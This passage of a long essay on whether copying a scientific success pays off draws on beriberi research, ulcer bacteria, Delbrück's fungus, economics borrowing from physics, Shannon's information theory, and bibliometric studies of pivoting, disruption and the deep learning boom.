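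In other respects naturalness compares well with Vulcan and the unified theory. Its users named an energy and backed a machine that could reach it, and the machine's results did not depend on their hopes. The baseline, which is the existing theory with a measured Higgs mass, still accounts for the LHC's collisions. Physicists have not settled when to stop relying on naturalness. They have reacted differently to the null results, and in *Social dilemmas in science* Gautheron studies a growing divide over supersymmetry between theorists and phenomenologists, who connect theories to experiments. Physicists once tolerated a cancellation of one part in ten and now tolerate one in a hundred or worse, without any agreed limit. Craig accepts that they should turn to other strategies once they have exhausted the promising ones based on naturalness, but theorists have proposed many new strategies of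 this kind in the past decade, so his condition does not set a date for stopping.

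## What happened when biology, medicine and economics borrowed a successful approach?

When two groups of researchers copy the same success and only one makes progress, the reason must lie in the new problem or in how they copied the success. Medicine, biology and economics provide three such pairs. Doctors following germ theory spent a long time searching for a beriberi microbe that does not exist, but the theory also helped researchers find the cause of most stomach ulcers. Max Delbrück helped to found molecular biology by studying viruses, then largely failed when he tried to study sensation in a similar way using a fungus, while two colleagues did well with a fly and a worm. Economists and geneticists both borrowed mathematics from physics, and it suited genetics better.

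### The beriberi microbe

In 1882 and 1883 Robert Koch identified the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and cholera. His method was to isolate a microbe from patients, grow it in a pure culture and show that the culture makes a healthy animal ill. The Dutch government hoped to use the same method to find the cause of beriberi, which numbs and paralyses the legs and can stop the heart. The disease was crippling Dutch forces in the East Indies, now Indonesia, so in 1886 the government sent out a commission with a young doctor named Christiaan Eijkman as assistant.

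Infection was a sensible guess for the cause of beriberi. In his Nobel lecture, *Antineuritic Vitamin and Beriberi*, Eijkman recalls that the disease came in epidemics, kept occurring in particular buildings and sometimes seemed to pass from person to person. A commission studying the disease found bacteria in the blood of some patients. It grew one kind that damaged animals' nerves after repeated injections, and found what looked like the same kind in the air of a barracks. The commission recommended disinfection, which did not work.

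A dietary explanation was already available. In 1882 the Japanese navy had more than 400 cases of beriberi per 1,000 men. Kanehiro Takaki, a naval doctor, thought that the sailors ate too much starch and too little protein, and persuaded the admiralty to serve more meat and vegetables and some barley in place of rice. Within five years the disease was gone. But Carter (1977) points out in *The Germ Theory, Beriberi, and the Deficiency Theory of Disease* that Takaki's theory was wrong and that his critics had good evidence against it. In the East Indies, for example, soldiers caught beriberi while their servants, who ate less meat, stayed healthy. The critics then ruled out diet altogether, which would have been justified only if they already knew everything that food has to contain.

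Eijkman stayed on in Java to look for the microbe, and the chickens at his laboratory began to stagger and fall over. He suspected an infection, but the birds he had kept apart as controls fell ill too. Then they all recovered. The laboratory keeper had been saving money by feeding them cooked white rice from the military hospital, until a new cook refused to give military rice to civilian chickens. The birds had eaten it from 17 June to 27 November, and the disease had lasted from 10 July until the last days of November. To test the connection, Eijkman fed some chickens polished rice and others unpolished rice, which keeps its thin inner skin. Those on polished rice fell ill, usually after three or four weeks, and the others did not.

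Adolphe Vorderman, a medical inspector, then looked for the same pattern in people. The colonial prisons of Java and the neighbouring island of Madura served whichever rice was customary locally, so they amounted to an experiment that was already under way. In 1896 he surveyed 101 of them, with nearly 300,000 inmates. Allchin, in a teaching history of the case, gives his results:

| Rice served | Prisons with beriberi | Prisoners with beriberi |
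|---|---|---|
| Half-polished | 2.7% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Mixed | 46% | 1 in 416 |
| Polished | 71% | 1 in 39 |

Vorderman also checked whether the buildings could be causing beriberi. A contagious disease should spread more easily in crowded prisons, but beriberi occurred in 9 of the 26 overcrowded ones and 32 of the 73 sparsely populated ones. He took unusual care to avoid bias. According to the James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests in medicine, he first wrote to ask about rice and beriberi without mentioning that he suspected a link. He kept the food sampling secret on his visits so that suppliers could not switch the rice. He gave experts the samples in bottles marked only with a letter or number, and he showed his colleagues the beriberi figures only after they had classified every prison.

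Even this did not settle what caused beriberi. Eijkman thought that starch gave rise to a nerve poison and that the skin of the grain contained an antidote. His successor, Gerrit Grijns, produced the chicken disease with a diet of cooked horse meat, which is not a starchy food, and in 1901 proposed that the birds lacked something their nerves needed. He was right, and the missing substance is now called thiamine, or vitamin B1. But *Beriberi* (1902), a report on a meeting of the British Medical Association, shows that the eminent specialist Patrick Manson still blamed a germ's toxin, arguing that the disease could enter a new country and spread there. The same year, a doctor in the East Indies published a trial in which asylum patients who ate mung beans escaped beriberi, while 42 per cent of those in the pavilions that relied on disinfection fell ill. He still concluded that beriberi was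 infectious and that better food helped patients resist it.

Allchin counts seventeen researchers who claimed between 1885 and 1906 to have found the microbe. The candidates included an amoeba, a spirillum and several unrelated bacteria. Koch's rules should have ruled out the first candidate, since the commission did not find its bacterium in every patient and could not produce the disease with a single injection. The researchers continued to rely on Koch's theory but applied his tests less strictly.

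Carter thinks germ theory helped researchers discover vitamins, although historians have often blamed it for delaying the discovery. British doctors had known since at least 1830 that scurvy comes from a lack of fresh food. Most lost interest because they could cure it with lemon juice. A few speculated about the missing ingredient, and two proposed in the 1840s that it was potash. Researchers trained in germ theory wanted to find a cause as well as a cure, and they routinely experimented on animals. Eijkman mistakenly thought that rice polishings contained an antidote, but this still led him to extract the active substance. Two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich, repeated the feeding experiments on guinea pigs and accidentally gave them scurvy, which allowed researchers to study the disease in the laboratory. Funk (1912) combined these results in a general theory of deficiency diseases.

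Carter is convincing about the methods of germ theory, but the theory itself did harm. The Japanese army kept applying it to beriberi long after the navy had changed its sailors' food. In the war with Russia of 1904–05, about 250,000 of the army's soldiers fell ill with beriberi and 27,000 died, according to the medical honour society Alpha Omega Alpha (2021), though Carter puts the cases nearer 200,000. A doctor who only wanted to prevent the disease would have done better to copy the navy's diet than Koch's laboratory methods.

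### The ulcer bacterium

For most of the twentieth century, doctors thought that stomach acid caused ulcers, a view summed up as "no acid, no ulcer". Drugs that reduce acid do heal ulcers, but the ulcers tend to come back. Pathologists had occasionally seen spiral bacteria in the stomach for about a hundred years but had not recognized their significance. One reason was that well-preserved samples of stomach lining were rare before 1970, as Robin Warren notes in his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter* (2005). By 1981, doctors could take fresh samples with a flexible endoscope, and Warren, a pathologist in Perth, was seeing the bacteria in some of them.

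*The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) describes what he did next with Barry Marshall, a trainee physician. The records of 25 patients with the bacteria showed no consistent pattern, so the two men began a study of 100 patients in which the investigators were blinded. At first they could not grow the bacteria, because the laboratory threw away its culture plates after two days if nothing unusual had appeared. Over Easter 1982 the technicians were busy with another outbreak and left the plates alone, and on the Tuesday there were colonies. The bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, turned up in every patient with a duodenal ulcer and in 80 per cent of those with a gastric ulcer. It was rare in patients whose ulcers came from anti-inflammatory drugs, so at least some of the exceptions had another known cause.

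Doctors resisted the findings. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down a summary for its annual conference, and the editor of *The Lancet* struggled to find reviewers who agreed that the full paper was important. The doubters were prejudiced, but they also had a reasonable objection, which was that the bacteria might settle in a stomach that was already damaged. Koch's rules called for infecting a healthy animal, but Marshall had failed to find one that would catch the disease, so he experimented on himself. A colleague took a sample of Marshall's stomach lining, and Marshall then swallowed about a billion of the bacteria. Ten days later he had severe gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, and a second sample was full of the bacteria.

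Marshall did not develop an ulcer, and his symptoms cleared up within two weeks, so the experiment showed only that the bacterium causes gastritis. The evidence that it also causes ulcers came from treating patients. Marshall found that bismuth, an old remedy, cleared the infection, but the infection returned unless patients also took an antibiotic. Later trials showed that ulcers rarely came back once the bacterium was gone, a result no acid-reducing drug could match. The Biomedical Scientist reports that in February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antimicrobial drugs for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium.

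Marshall and Warren applied germ theory, which was a century old and had failed badly on beriberi, to peptic ulcers, a disease most specialists thought they understood. Unlike the beriberi researchers, they had one organism that other laboratories could find, grow and kill, and killing it had the expected effect on patients each time.

### Delbrück's fungus

Max Delbrück trained as a physicist. In his oral history, *How It Was*, he traces his move into biology to a 1932 lecture in which the physicist Niels Bohr suggested that ideas from quantum mechanics might apply to life. He went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 to learn fruit fly genetics. William Hayes's memoir of him, in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), records that he found the start frustrating and the specialists' jargon a barrier. He soon switched to bacteriophages (phages),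 viruses that infect bacteria.

Delbrück wanted to know how genes copy themselves, so he studied phages, viruses that infect bacteria and do little except copy themselves. About half an hour after a phage enters a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more copies. Each copy can make a visible clear spot in a layer of bacteria, so an experimenter can count the viruses by counting the spots.

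Experiments with bacteria and phages also produced numbers large enough to decide between theories. In 1943 Delbrück and Salvador Luria asked whether bacteria become resistant to phages in response to an attack or through chance mutations beforehand. If resistance is a response to the attack, each bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and parallel cultures should contain similar numbers of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If resistance comes from chance mutations, one that happens early will leave many resistant descendants, and a few cultures should have far more survivors than the rest. Luria and Delbrück found a variance many times larger than the mean, so the mutations had happened before the attack.

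By about 1950 Delbrück thought that other capable researchers could carry on the phage work, and he looked for an equally simple organism in which to study sensation. After a brief trial with a purple bacterium he chose the fungus *Phycomyces*. Its tall stalks, each a single cell, grow towards light, against gravity, into the wind and away from nearby objects. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, the fungus adapts to brightness over a roughly ten-billion-fold range, much as the human eye does. In 1956 Delbrück and Werner Reichardt published a mathematical model of this adaptation that influenced work on other senses.

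But *Phycomyces* lacked most of what had made phages useful. Its sexual cycle took several months to produce offspring with new combinations of genes. Its spores each contain several nuclei, so healthy copies of a gene in some nuclei can mask a mutation in another. It also has no nerves, and Delbrück conceded in 1969 that studying it could reveal nothing about the electrical signals that most sensory physiologists regarded as essential. He hoped to learn about the earlier steps, between the arrival of light and the start of a signal, which he expected to be similar in the fungus and in animals.

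The fungus and animal eyes also turned out to detect light with different molecules. Animal eyes use proteins that hold retinal, a relative of vitamin A. Delbrück's last paper, in 1981, gave good evidence that the fungus uses a flavin, a relative of vitamin B2. Geneticists confirmed this in 2006 when they identified the receptor, using a gene already known from *Neurospora*, a mould whose genetics are much easier to study. Polaino, Villalobos-Escobedo and colleagues (2017) identified another gene involved in the fungus's response to light, about fifty years after researchers isolated the first mutants.

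In the encyclopedia entry *Delbrück, Max*, Robinson judges that the fungus *Phycomyces* had too little in common with animals for the work to be very relevant to animal perception. That seems right, though the flavin result was a real discovery about fungi. Delbrück also had a warning at the time, when nobody else from the phage group moved to *Phycomyces* with him. He did recruit a group, mainly of physicists, and ran workshops that drew visitors from several countries.

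### Benzer's flies and Brenner's worm

Seymour Benzer, another physicist who had turned to phages, used them in the 1950s to map the inside of a single gene. In the 1960s he too moved on to behaviour, and he chose to study the fruit fly, which Delbrück had given up. With more than 100,000 neurons, the fly is not a simple organism, but it breeds in about ten days, and geneticists had been mapping its genes for half a century.

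Benzer borrowed a method from phage research, in which researchers damage genes at random in a large population and use a quick test to find the rare individuals that behave differently. In 1967 he described a way to sort flies by their attraction to light. He put treated flies in a tube, knocked them to one end, gave them a few seconds to run towards a lamp at the other, and moved the ones that ran to a fresh tube. After several rounds the flies were sorted by how often they had run, so he could select abnormal ones without watching each fly.

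In 1971 Benzer and his student Ronald Konopka used this approach to study the daily rhythm of flies. They found one mutant with no rhythm, one with a cycle of about 19 hours and one with a cycle of about 28 hours. All three mutations lay in the same place on the X chromosome, which suggested that one gene helped control the rhythm. Other researchers isolated the gene, called *period*, in 1984. Humans have related genes, and in 2001 geneticists traced an inherited tendency to fall asleep and wake very early to a mutation in one of them.

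Sydney Brenner had used phages to help show that the genetic code is read in groups of three letters. In 1963 he wrote to the head of his laboratory that the classical problems of molecular biology were nearly solved, and proposed to study development and the nervous system in a small animal. He settled on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm a millimetre long with 302 neurons and a generation time of about three days. Most of the worms fertilise themselves, so when a worm has a mutation on one chromosome of a pair, a quarter of its offspring have it on both without any planned mating. Occasional males make crosses possible. In 1974 Brenner reported about 300 mutants in about 100 genes, 77 of which affected movement.

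Research on the worm succeeded, though not quite as Brenner had planned. His colleagues traced the ancestry of every cell in its body and found that 131 of them always die during development. By studying mutants in which these cells survive, researchers found the genes that control this cell death. Mammals have related genes that matter in cancer. The group also published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system in 1986, but biologists could not predict the worm's behavior from the diagram alone.

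Simplicity therefore helped these researchers less than Delbrück had expected. The fungus was simpler than the fly and the worm, but the phage, the fly and the worm all had fast genetics, which let an experimenter go from a changed gene to a changed organism and back within days or weeks. They also shared the relevant parts with the organisms that biologists ultimately cared about, since phages carry genes, and flies and worms have neurons. The fungus had no nerves, a known difference from animals that Mary Hesse would call a negative analogy, and Delbrück chose to work around it.

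### Did economists borrow energy?

In the 1870s, economists began to explain prices by *utility*, the satisfaction people get from goods. In *More Heat than Light* (1989), the historian Philip Mirowski argued that they had taken the idea from the physics of energy. Hands (2025), in *JHET Interviews*, records Mirowski calling the resulting theory of prices "bowdlerized energetics". Mirowski points out that William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras, Irving Fisher and Alfred Marshall all acknowledged the connection in print. In 1892, Fisher published a table that matched particles to individuals, force to marginal utility and energy to utility.

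The likeness is easy to see in symbols. Suppose that a force with components Fᵢ moves a particle through small distances dxᵢ. If the force comes from a potential energy V, then

Σ Fᵢdxᵢ = −dV = dT,

where T is the particle's kinetic energy. Now suppose that a shopper, who has already chosen the best affordable basket, changes the quantity of each good by a small amount dxᵢ. If pᵢ is the price of each good, U is utility and λ is the extra utility from one more unit of money, then

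λ Σ pᵢdxᵢ = dU.

When economists borrowed the mathematics of energy from physics, they replaced forces with prices, distances with quantities of goods, and potential energy with utility, with its sign reversed. But they had no counterpart to kinetic energy. In physics, potential energy lost equals kinetic energy gained, so the sum of the two stays constant. Economists have no reason to think that a shopper's spending and satisfaction add up to a constant, and the two are measured in different units. Mirowski thought that economists had copied half of a theory whose point was conservation, and that their own theory was incoherent without a conservation principle.

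Historians and economists responded to Mirowski's book in *Non-natural Social Science* (1993), a volume published by the journal *History of Political Economy*. Wade Hands accepted that the energy metaphor had actively influenced economics but thought its role was much smaller than Mirowski claimed. Avi Cohen supported some of Mirowski's claims about later disputes over capital but thought he greatly overstated how serious a flaw the missing conservation law was. A. W. Coats found the history suggestive but not persuasive because it left out so much of economics. Margaret Schabas saw nothing wrong with exchange between physics and economics as long as it was fair.

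Cohen has the stronger argument about conservation. The shopper's equation follows from choosing the most satisfying basket that a budget allows, and the same mathematics works for any quantity that somebody wants to maximise, whether or not it is conserved. The theory does assume that satisfaction shares another property of potential energy, which is that the total change between two points does not depend on the path between them. This implies that, once shoppers have been compensated for the change in their purchasing power, a small rise in the price of coffee affects purchases of tea exactly as an equal rise in the price of tea affects purchases of coffee. Economists can test that prediction, and spending data have often contradicted it. This is a more useful criticism than the missing conservation law because it concerns an assumption that the theory makes.

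The dispute resurfaced as an argument over whether economists have "physics envy". In *Do economists have physics envy? (Part 2)* (Noahpinion, 2016), the economist Noah Smith agreed that economists had once taken ideas from physics but said he knew of none who now read physics papers. Much of their theory comes from games of strategy, which have little in common with physics. Mirowski replies to such arguments that economists cannot dismiss their origins, since they still picture a market as a machine that moves goods to where they belong. Both could be right, because economists can keep habits that came from physics without reading physics papers.

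Some economists have borrowed from physics more cautiously. *The ironies of physics envy* (Mirowski, 1989) quotes a 1937 letter in which Joseph Schumpeter wrote, "We must not copy out actual arguments", but added that physics could teach economists how to build an exact argument. Jan Tinbergen, another cautious borrower, took his doctorate at Leiden under the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, with a thesis on minimum problems in physics and economics. In the HOPE volume, Marcel Boumans describes Ehrenfest and Tinbergen as a case of "limited physics transfer", in which the analogy lay in the formalism.

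Tinbergen's 1931 study of shipbuilding shows how that could work. When there are too many ships, freight rates fall and owners order fewer, but the effect on the fleet arrives only after the time it takes to build a ship. If f(t) is the amount by which the world's tonnage exceeds its trend, then

f′(t) = −a f(t − θ),

where θ is the delay and a measures how strongly owners react. If aθ is π/2, the solution is a steady wave that repeats every 4θ. A delay of two years therefore gives a cycle of eight, which is about what Tinbergen saw in the shipping figures. Nothing in the equation stands for energy or force. Tinbergen could estimate both constants from records of the trade, and a shipbroker could have told him if the delay was wrong.

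### Fisher's gas of genes

The statistician R. A. Fisher (no relation to Irving Fisher) studied the theory of gases at Cambridge before he turned to genetics. In 1922 he compared natural selection to that theory. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any one molecule, because the random effects of individual collisions average out. Fisher thought he could similarly predict how common a gene would become in a large population without following individual animals.

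The comparison worked because genes pass through a mating intact, as molecules pass through a collision. Biologists before Gregor Mendel had often supposed that a child's traits are a blend of its parents' traits. If parents mate at random, blending halves the variance of a trait in every generation, so natural selection would soon have no variation left to act on. With Mendel's genes, chance removes only 1/(2N) of the genetic variance in each generation of a population with N breeding members, or one part in 20,000 for 10,000 breeding animals. Geneticists thus had something very close to the conservation law that economists lacked.

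Fisher treated the random changes in gene frequency as a kind of diffusion, but he dropped a term and at first got 1/(4N) for the fraction of genetic variation lost each generation. Sewall Wright used a different method and found a loss twice as fast, and Fisher published a correction in 1930. In 1956 Peter Buri reported an experimental test of the theory with 107 small populations of fruit flies. Each population had 16 parents per generation and started with equal numbers of two versions of an eye-colour gene. After 19 generations, more than half of the populations had lost one of the versions, which is roughly what the theory predicts if somewhat fewer than 16 flies were breeding on equal terms.

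In 1930 Fisher proved that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. He compared this result to the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder increases, but he also listed differences between the two. For example, species die out, whereas physical systems in thermodynamics are permanent, and a change in the environment can reduce fitness. Ernst Mayr later complained that this approach treated genes as beans in a bag and neglected how they act together. His complaint is partly valid for traits that depend on particular combinations of genes, but breeders and geneticists still use the equations.

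### Shannon's warning

Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Laboratories, founded information theory in 1948 to find out how much a telephone line or radio link can carry. He measured the uncertainty of a message source by its *entropy*,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible message and the answer is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Within a few years psychologists, biologists, linguists and economists were all using the theory, and in 1956 Shannon published a one-page editorial called "The Bandwagon" to cool them down. He thought that many of these uses would prove fruitful. But the core of the subject was a branch of mathematics built for communication engineers, and applying it elsewhere took more than translating words. If a person sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, he wrote, that is an experimental fact and not a mathematical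 one, and somebody has to test it.

Psychologists tested whether thought could be measured in bits, with mixed results. In 1954 Paul Fitts found that the time people need to move a hand to a target of width W at a distance D grows in proportion to log₂(2D/W), as if the hand could transmit only a limited number of bits per second. Designers still use his law to decide how large to make buttons on a screen. George Miller found in 1956 that people who judge a single quality, such as the pitch of a tone, can reliably tell apart only about six or seven values, or roughly 2.5 bits. But he found that short-term memory has no fixed capacity in bits. People remember about as many words as digits, though a word carries far more information, so Miller measured memory in "chunks" instead. Most psychologists eventually stopped measuring thought in bits.

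Biologists were attracted to codes. In 1957 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel asked how a cell could read a string of genetic letters in threes without punctuation. They assumed that starting in the wrong place must produce nonsense. Four letters make 64 triplets. AAA and the three others like it are ruled out, because a cell could start reading AAAAAA at the wrong letter and still get AAA. The other 60 fall into 20 groups of three, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, and only one triplet from each group can be used, since ABCABC contains the other two. That allows at most 20 words, exactly the number of amino acids that proteins are made from. But the theory was wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave a cell extract a genetic message consisting of a single repeated letter, which should have been meaningless under the theory, and the extract made a protein from it.

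Information theory lasted best where people were actually sending, storing or predicting messages. It underlies data compression and error correction, and developers train language models by minimising cross-entropy, which comes from the same theory and measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The theory also applies directly to gambling when the bettor receives a noisy message in Shannon's sense. In 1956 John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's, considered a bettor who gets tips over an unreliable wire. If the bets pay even money and each tip is right with probability p, the bettor's fortune grows fastest in the long run when he stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of it each time. It then doubles at an average rate of 1 − H times per bet, where H is the entropy, in bits, of whether the tip is right. If the tips are right 60 per cent of the time, he should stake a fifth of his money and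 can expect to double it about every 34 bets.

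## How often does following a breakthrough pay off across science?

Nobody knows how often copying a breakthrough works. We can't estimate the rate from the cases in the last two chapters, because historians chose them after seeing how they turned out. Suppose scientists have tried 1,000 such imitations, and historians wrote about ten successes and ten failures. Half of the famous cases would be successes, whether 100 or 900 of the imitations had worked.

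Most failures leave few records, because a researcher who spends a year on a borrowed method and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing about it. The failed search for a beriberi microbe is an exception, well known because the searchers announced discoveries and so many people had the disease. Successes are also hard to trace. Students learn science by copying solved problems, as Kuhn observed, so an imitation that works soon looks like ordinary science. Many engineers have treated a vibrating machine part as a pendulum, for example, but nobody compiles a history of those cases.

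The count also depends on when it is made. In 1844 Bessel inferred that Procyon had a companion, but nobody saw it until 1896, so an astronomer counting in 1890 might well have listed it among the failures.

A reliable rate would require a list of attempts compiled before their results were known. Databases of scientific papers come fairly close because they include millions of forgotten papers, though they omit unpublished work. But no database marks which papers imitate an earlier success, so the large studies have had to measure something related, such as how far researchers stray from their own earlier work.

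### The pivot penalty

Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, with several colleagues, measured this distance in 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. They counted how often a paper cites each journal and compared the counts with those for the author's papers from the previous three years. If R is the list of counts for the new paper and P the list for the earlier ones, the size of the author's move, or *pivot*, is

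1 − (R · P) / (|R| |P|).

A paper's pivot is 0 if it cites the same journals as the author's earlier work in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose an author has always cited two journals equally. A new paper that splits its citations evenly between one of those journals and a journal the author has never cited has a pivot of 0.5.

The team called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits about 7 per cent of the time, and those with the largest pivots about 2 per cent. This gap, the *pivot penalty*, has grown over the decades and also appears in patents.

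Weaker researchers may change direction more often, which could explain the penalty. To check, the team studied scientists who had cited a paper that was later retracted. The retraction gave them a reason to change direction that had little to do with their ability. Compared with similar scientists, they moved further from their earlier work after the retraction, and fewer of their papers became hits. The test is imperfect because a retraction might also hurt the reputation of scientists who had relied on the paper. The penalty appeared again in 2020, when researchers from many fields turned to COVID-19.

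One evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes reviews of research, praised the data but suggested that the rewards for pivoting may arrive late, that journals' preferences may have changed, and that the measure would work better with fields than with journals. The last objection is the weakest, because the team repeated the analysis with 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals and still found a penalty. Late rewards are harder to rule out, because other researchers have found that interdisciplinary work takes longer to gain recognition.

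Narrower samples also show an advantage to staying in one field. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, researchers who became more specialised by one standard deviation received about 25 per cent more citations per paper, though the advantage shrank as their careers went on. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral applicants who changed subject by the average distance were 0.8 percentage points less likely to get in, against an acceptance rate of 15 per cent. These applicants hadn't yet done any research in the new programme, so at least part of the disadvantage of changing fields comes from how other people judge those who do it. Admissions committees may be right to expect newcomers to struggle.

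This evidence concerns researchers who change fields, but ideas can also spread without researchers moving. An economist who borrows equations from physics but cites only economics journals does not count as pivoting, while Delbrück's move from physics to phages was a very large pivot. The pivot penalty is therefore weak evidence about copying itself, though it does suggest that someone who brings a method into an unfamiliar field usually lacks knowledge that people already working there have.

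*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists through the years when the LHC was finding only what existing theory had predicted and astrophysical experiments were becoming more attractive. The effort of learning a new subject influenced which areas they moved into, and they tended to choose ones where they could reuse what they knew. Gautheron adds that adapting isn't the same as innovating, because a scientist may change subject merely to conform.

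### Replacing an idea in the same field

A popular theory holds that breakthroughs come from combining distant ideas. If so, borrowing from far away should be a good bet. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, tested the theory on more than 40 million papers. They scored each one for unusual combinations of cited journals and for *disruption*, which is

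D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score means later authors cite the paper instead of the work it built on. The 1953 paper on the double helix scores 0.96, and the 2001 draft of the human genome scores −0.005.

Li and colleagues found that papers with more unusual combinations of sources tended to be less disruptive, in every broad field and period they examined. Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, for example, helped to found computer science, and its seven references were standard works of logic and mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that most breakthroughs displace a dominant idea in their own field by doing the same job better. Among highly cited papers with a disruption score above 0.2, 52 per cent shared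 a field label with their most-cited reference, compared with the 1.4 per cent expected if fields were random.

Random fields make a poor baseline, because nearly all scientists cite their own field more than chance would predict. It is better to compare disruptive papers with each other. Among these, the most disruptive papers score about 20 places higher than the least disruptive, on a scale of 100, for similarity of topic to their most-cited reference. The gap shrinks to about 5 places after adjusting for shared field, age and citations. The team also found that nearly all of ten landmark papers had displaced a dominant idea. But it had chosen those papers by asking experts to name, in hindsight, work that disrupted their fields.

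The negative link between unusual sources and disruption also depends on the method. In 2022 Lin and Wu, working with James Evans, reported a positive link in 35 million papers. They scored a paper by its typical pair of cited journals in that study, and by its more unusual pairs in 2025. The newer choice seems better suited to the question, but the result deserves some caution because its sign changes with this choice. Longer reference lists also lower D, whether or not a paper's ideas are less original, because a later author is more likely to cite one of the paper's sources.

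Even if Li and colleagues are right, copying can still succeed. Marshall and Warren used germ theory, which came from outside the study of ulcers, to displace the acid theory of ulcers. A database would record their work as a medical paper that displaced other medical papers, and the count of unusual journals would not show the borrowing because germ theory had long been part of medicine. Li and colleagues' result does count against mixing distant fields for the sake of novelty. A borrowed idea has to answer a question the field already has better than the leading theory does.

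### Researchers who followed deep learning

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years most of machine learning had turned to *deep learning*, which trains networks with many layers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) studied how established researchers responded. It followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those conferences until 2022.

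For each year, the study scored how similar the text of a researcher's new papers was to that of their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. It measured impact by ranking the papers' citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year. It then compared each researcher's years of higher and lower similarity, adjusting for co-authors and past performance. After 2013, a 10-point increase in similarity was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The drop in rank was close to zero until 2015 and grew later.

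The popularity of the new topics explains some of this citation penalty, which shrank by about a fifth when Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic. The cohort also fell from 1,398 active authors in 2012 to 588 in 2015, but the penalty remained after the team adjusted for those who had left. A separate test, with less clear results, compared 926 pairs of researchers who had been similar before 2013, one of whom was more persistent afterwards. The more persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only one point lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

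This doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because the pivot study averages over moves in every direction, and most of them lead to subjects that are not booming. Bao and colleagues looked at one field during one of the fastest booms in the history of science, and people chose to study that boom because deep learning had succeeded. A researcher choosing what to work on in 2013 didn't know that it would. To estimate how much following a breakthrough usually helps, a study would have to include enthusiasms that faded, such as the rush to measure thought in bits that Shannon warned about. Bao and colleagues also counted researchers as having adapted if they took up any new subject, even one unrelated to deep learning, so they didn't measure imitation.

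Citations are a poor test of a borrowed approach. Researchers who adopt a method cite its founders and one another, so their citation counts rise whether or not the method is sound. The seventeen researchers who mistakenly claimed to have found the beriberi microbe could have collected many citations by discussing one another's bacteria. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate reviewers' preferences from real differences in quality, and they warn against reading their results as advice to chase trends.

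### Do citation counts create crowds?

Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, blame citation counts for a slowdown in science. In their model, an idea passes through exploration, breakthrough and incremental advance. Breakthroughs depend on early, exploratory papers, but those papers attract few citations. Over the past fifty years, universities and funders have increasingly judged scientists by citations, which rewards work on mature topics, where more colleagues can cite it. They argue that fewer scientists therefore explore new ideas, and fewer ideas become breakthroughs.

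Their best example begins in 1967, when biologists isolated a heat-loving bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park. In 1976 other scientists extracted the enzyme that the bacterium uses to copy its DNA. In the 1980s Kary Mullis invented a way to copy a piece of DNA millions of times by repeatedly heating and cooling it, but the heat destroyed the enzyme he used, so somebody had to add more in every round. The hot-spring enzyme survived the heat, so a machine could do the work, and the technique is now essential wherever scientists analyse DNA. Judged by citations in 1980, the biologists would have received little credit, because neither the 1967 paper nor the 1976 one had attracted much attention. But this case, too, is famous because it succeeded, so it cannot show how many studies of unusual bacteria led nowhere.

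The main rival explanation is that good ideas are getting harder to find because scientists have already found the easy ones. Bhattacharya and Packalen reply that people have wrongly believed this before. In 1894, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics, the physicist Albert Michelson said that the important fundamental laws of physics were all known. His mistake does not settle whether ideas are harder to find now. The cost of developing a new drug has doubled about every nine years, and either explanation could account for that.

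Some evidence counts against the incentive explanation. A 2013 study of 17.9 million papers, which Li and colleagues discuss, found that papers with unusual combinations of sources, a sign of novelty, tended to be cited more. Scientists also switch topics more often than they used to, according to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019). In the deep learning study, people who stayed with their old work gained papers but lost citations, so a university that counts papers may discourage change more than one that counts citations. The share of papers with a positive disruption score has fallen furthest in the arts and humanities, where citation counts have generally mattered less to careers.

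None of this refutes Bhattacharya and Packalen, whose main concern is crowding. Scientists may switch topics often and still crowd into the same ones, as many did after AlexNet. Some evidence also supports the wider claim that careers reward safe choices. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, while the tools favoured established fields. Bhattacharya and Packalen also cite a funding scheme that tolerated early failure and produced 97 per cent more breakthrough papers, though the researchers who studied it used citations to identify breakthroughs. Incentives probably lead scientists to crowd into the same topics, but nobody has shown that citation counts caused the slowdown.

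### The oncogene bandwagon

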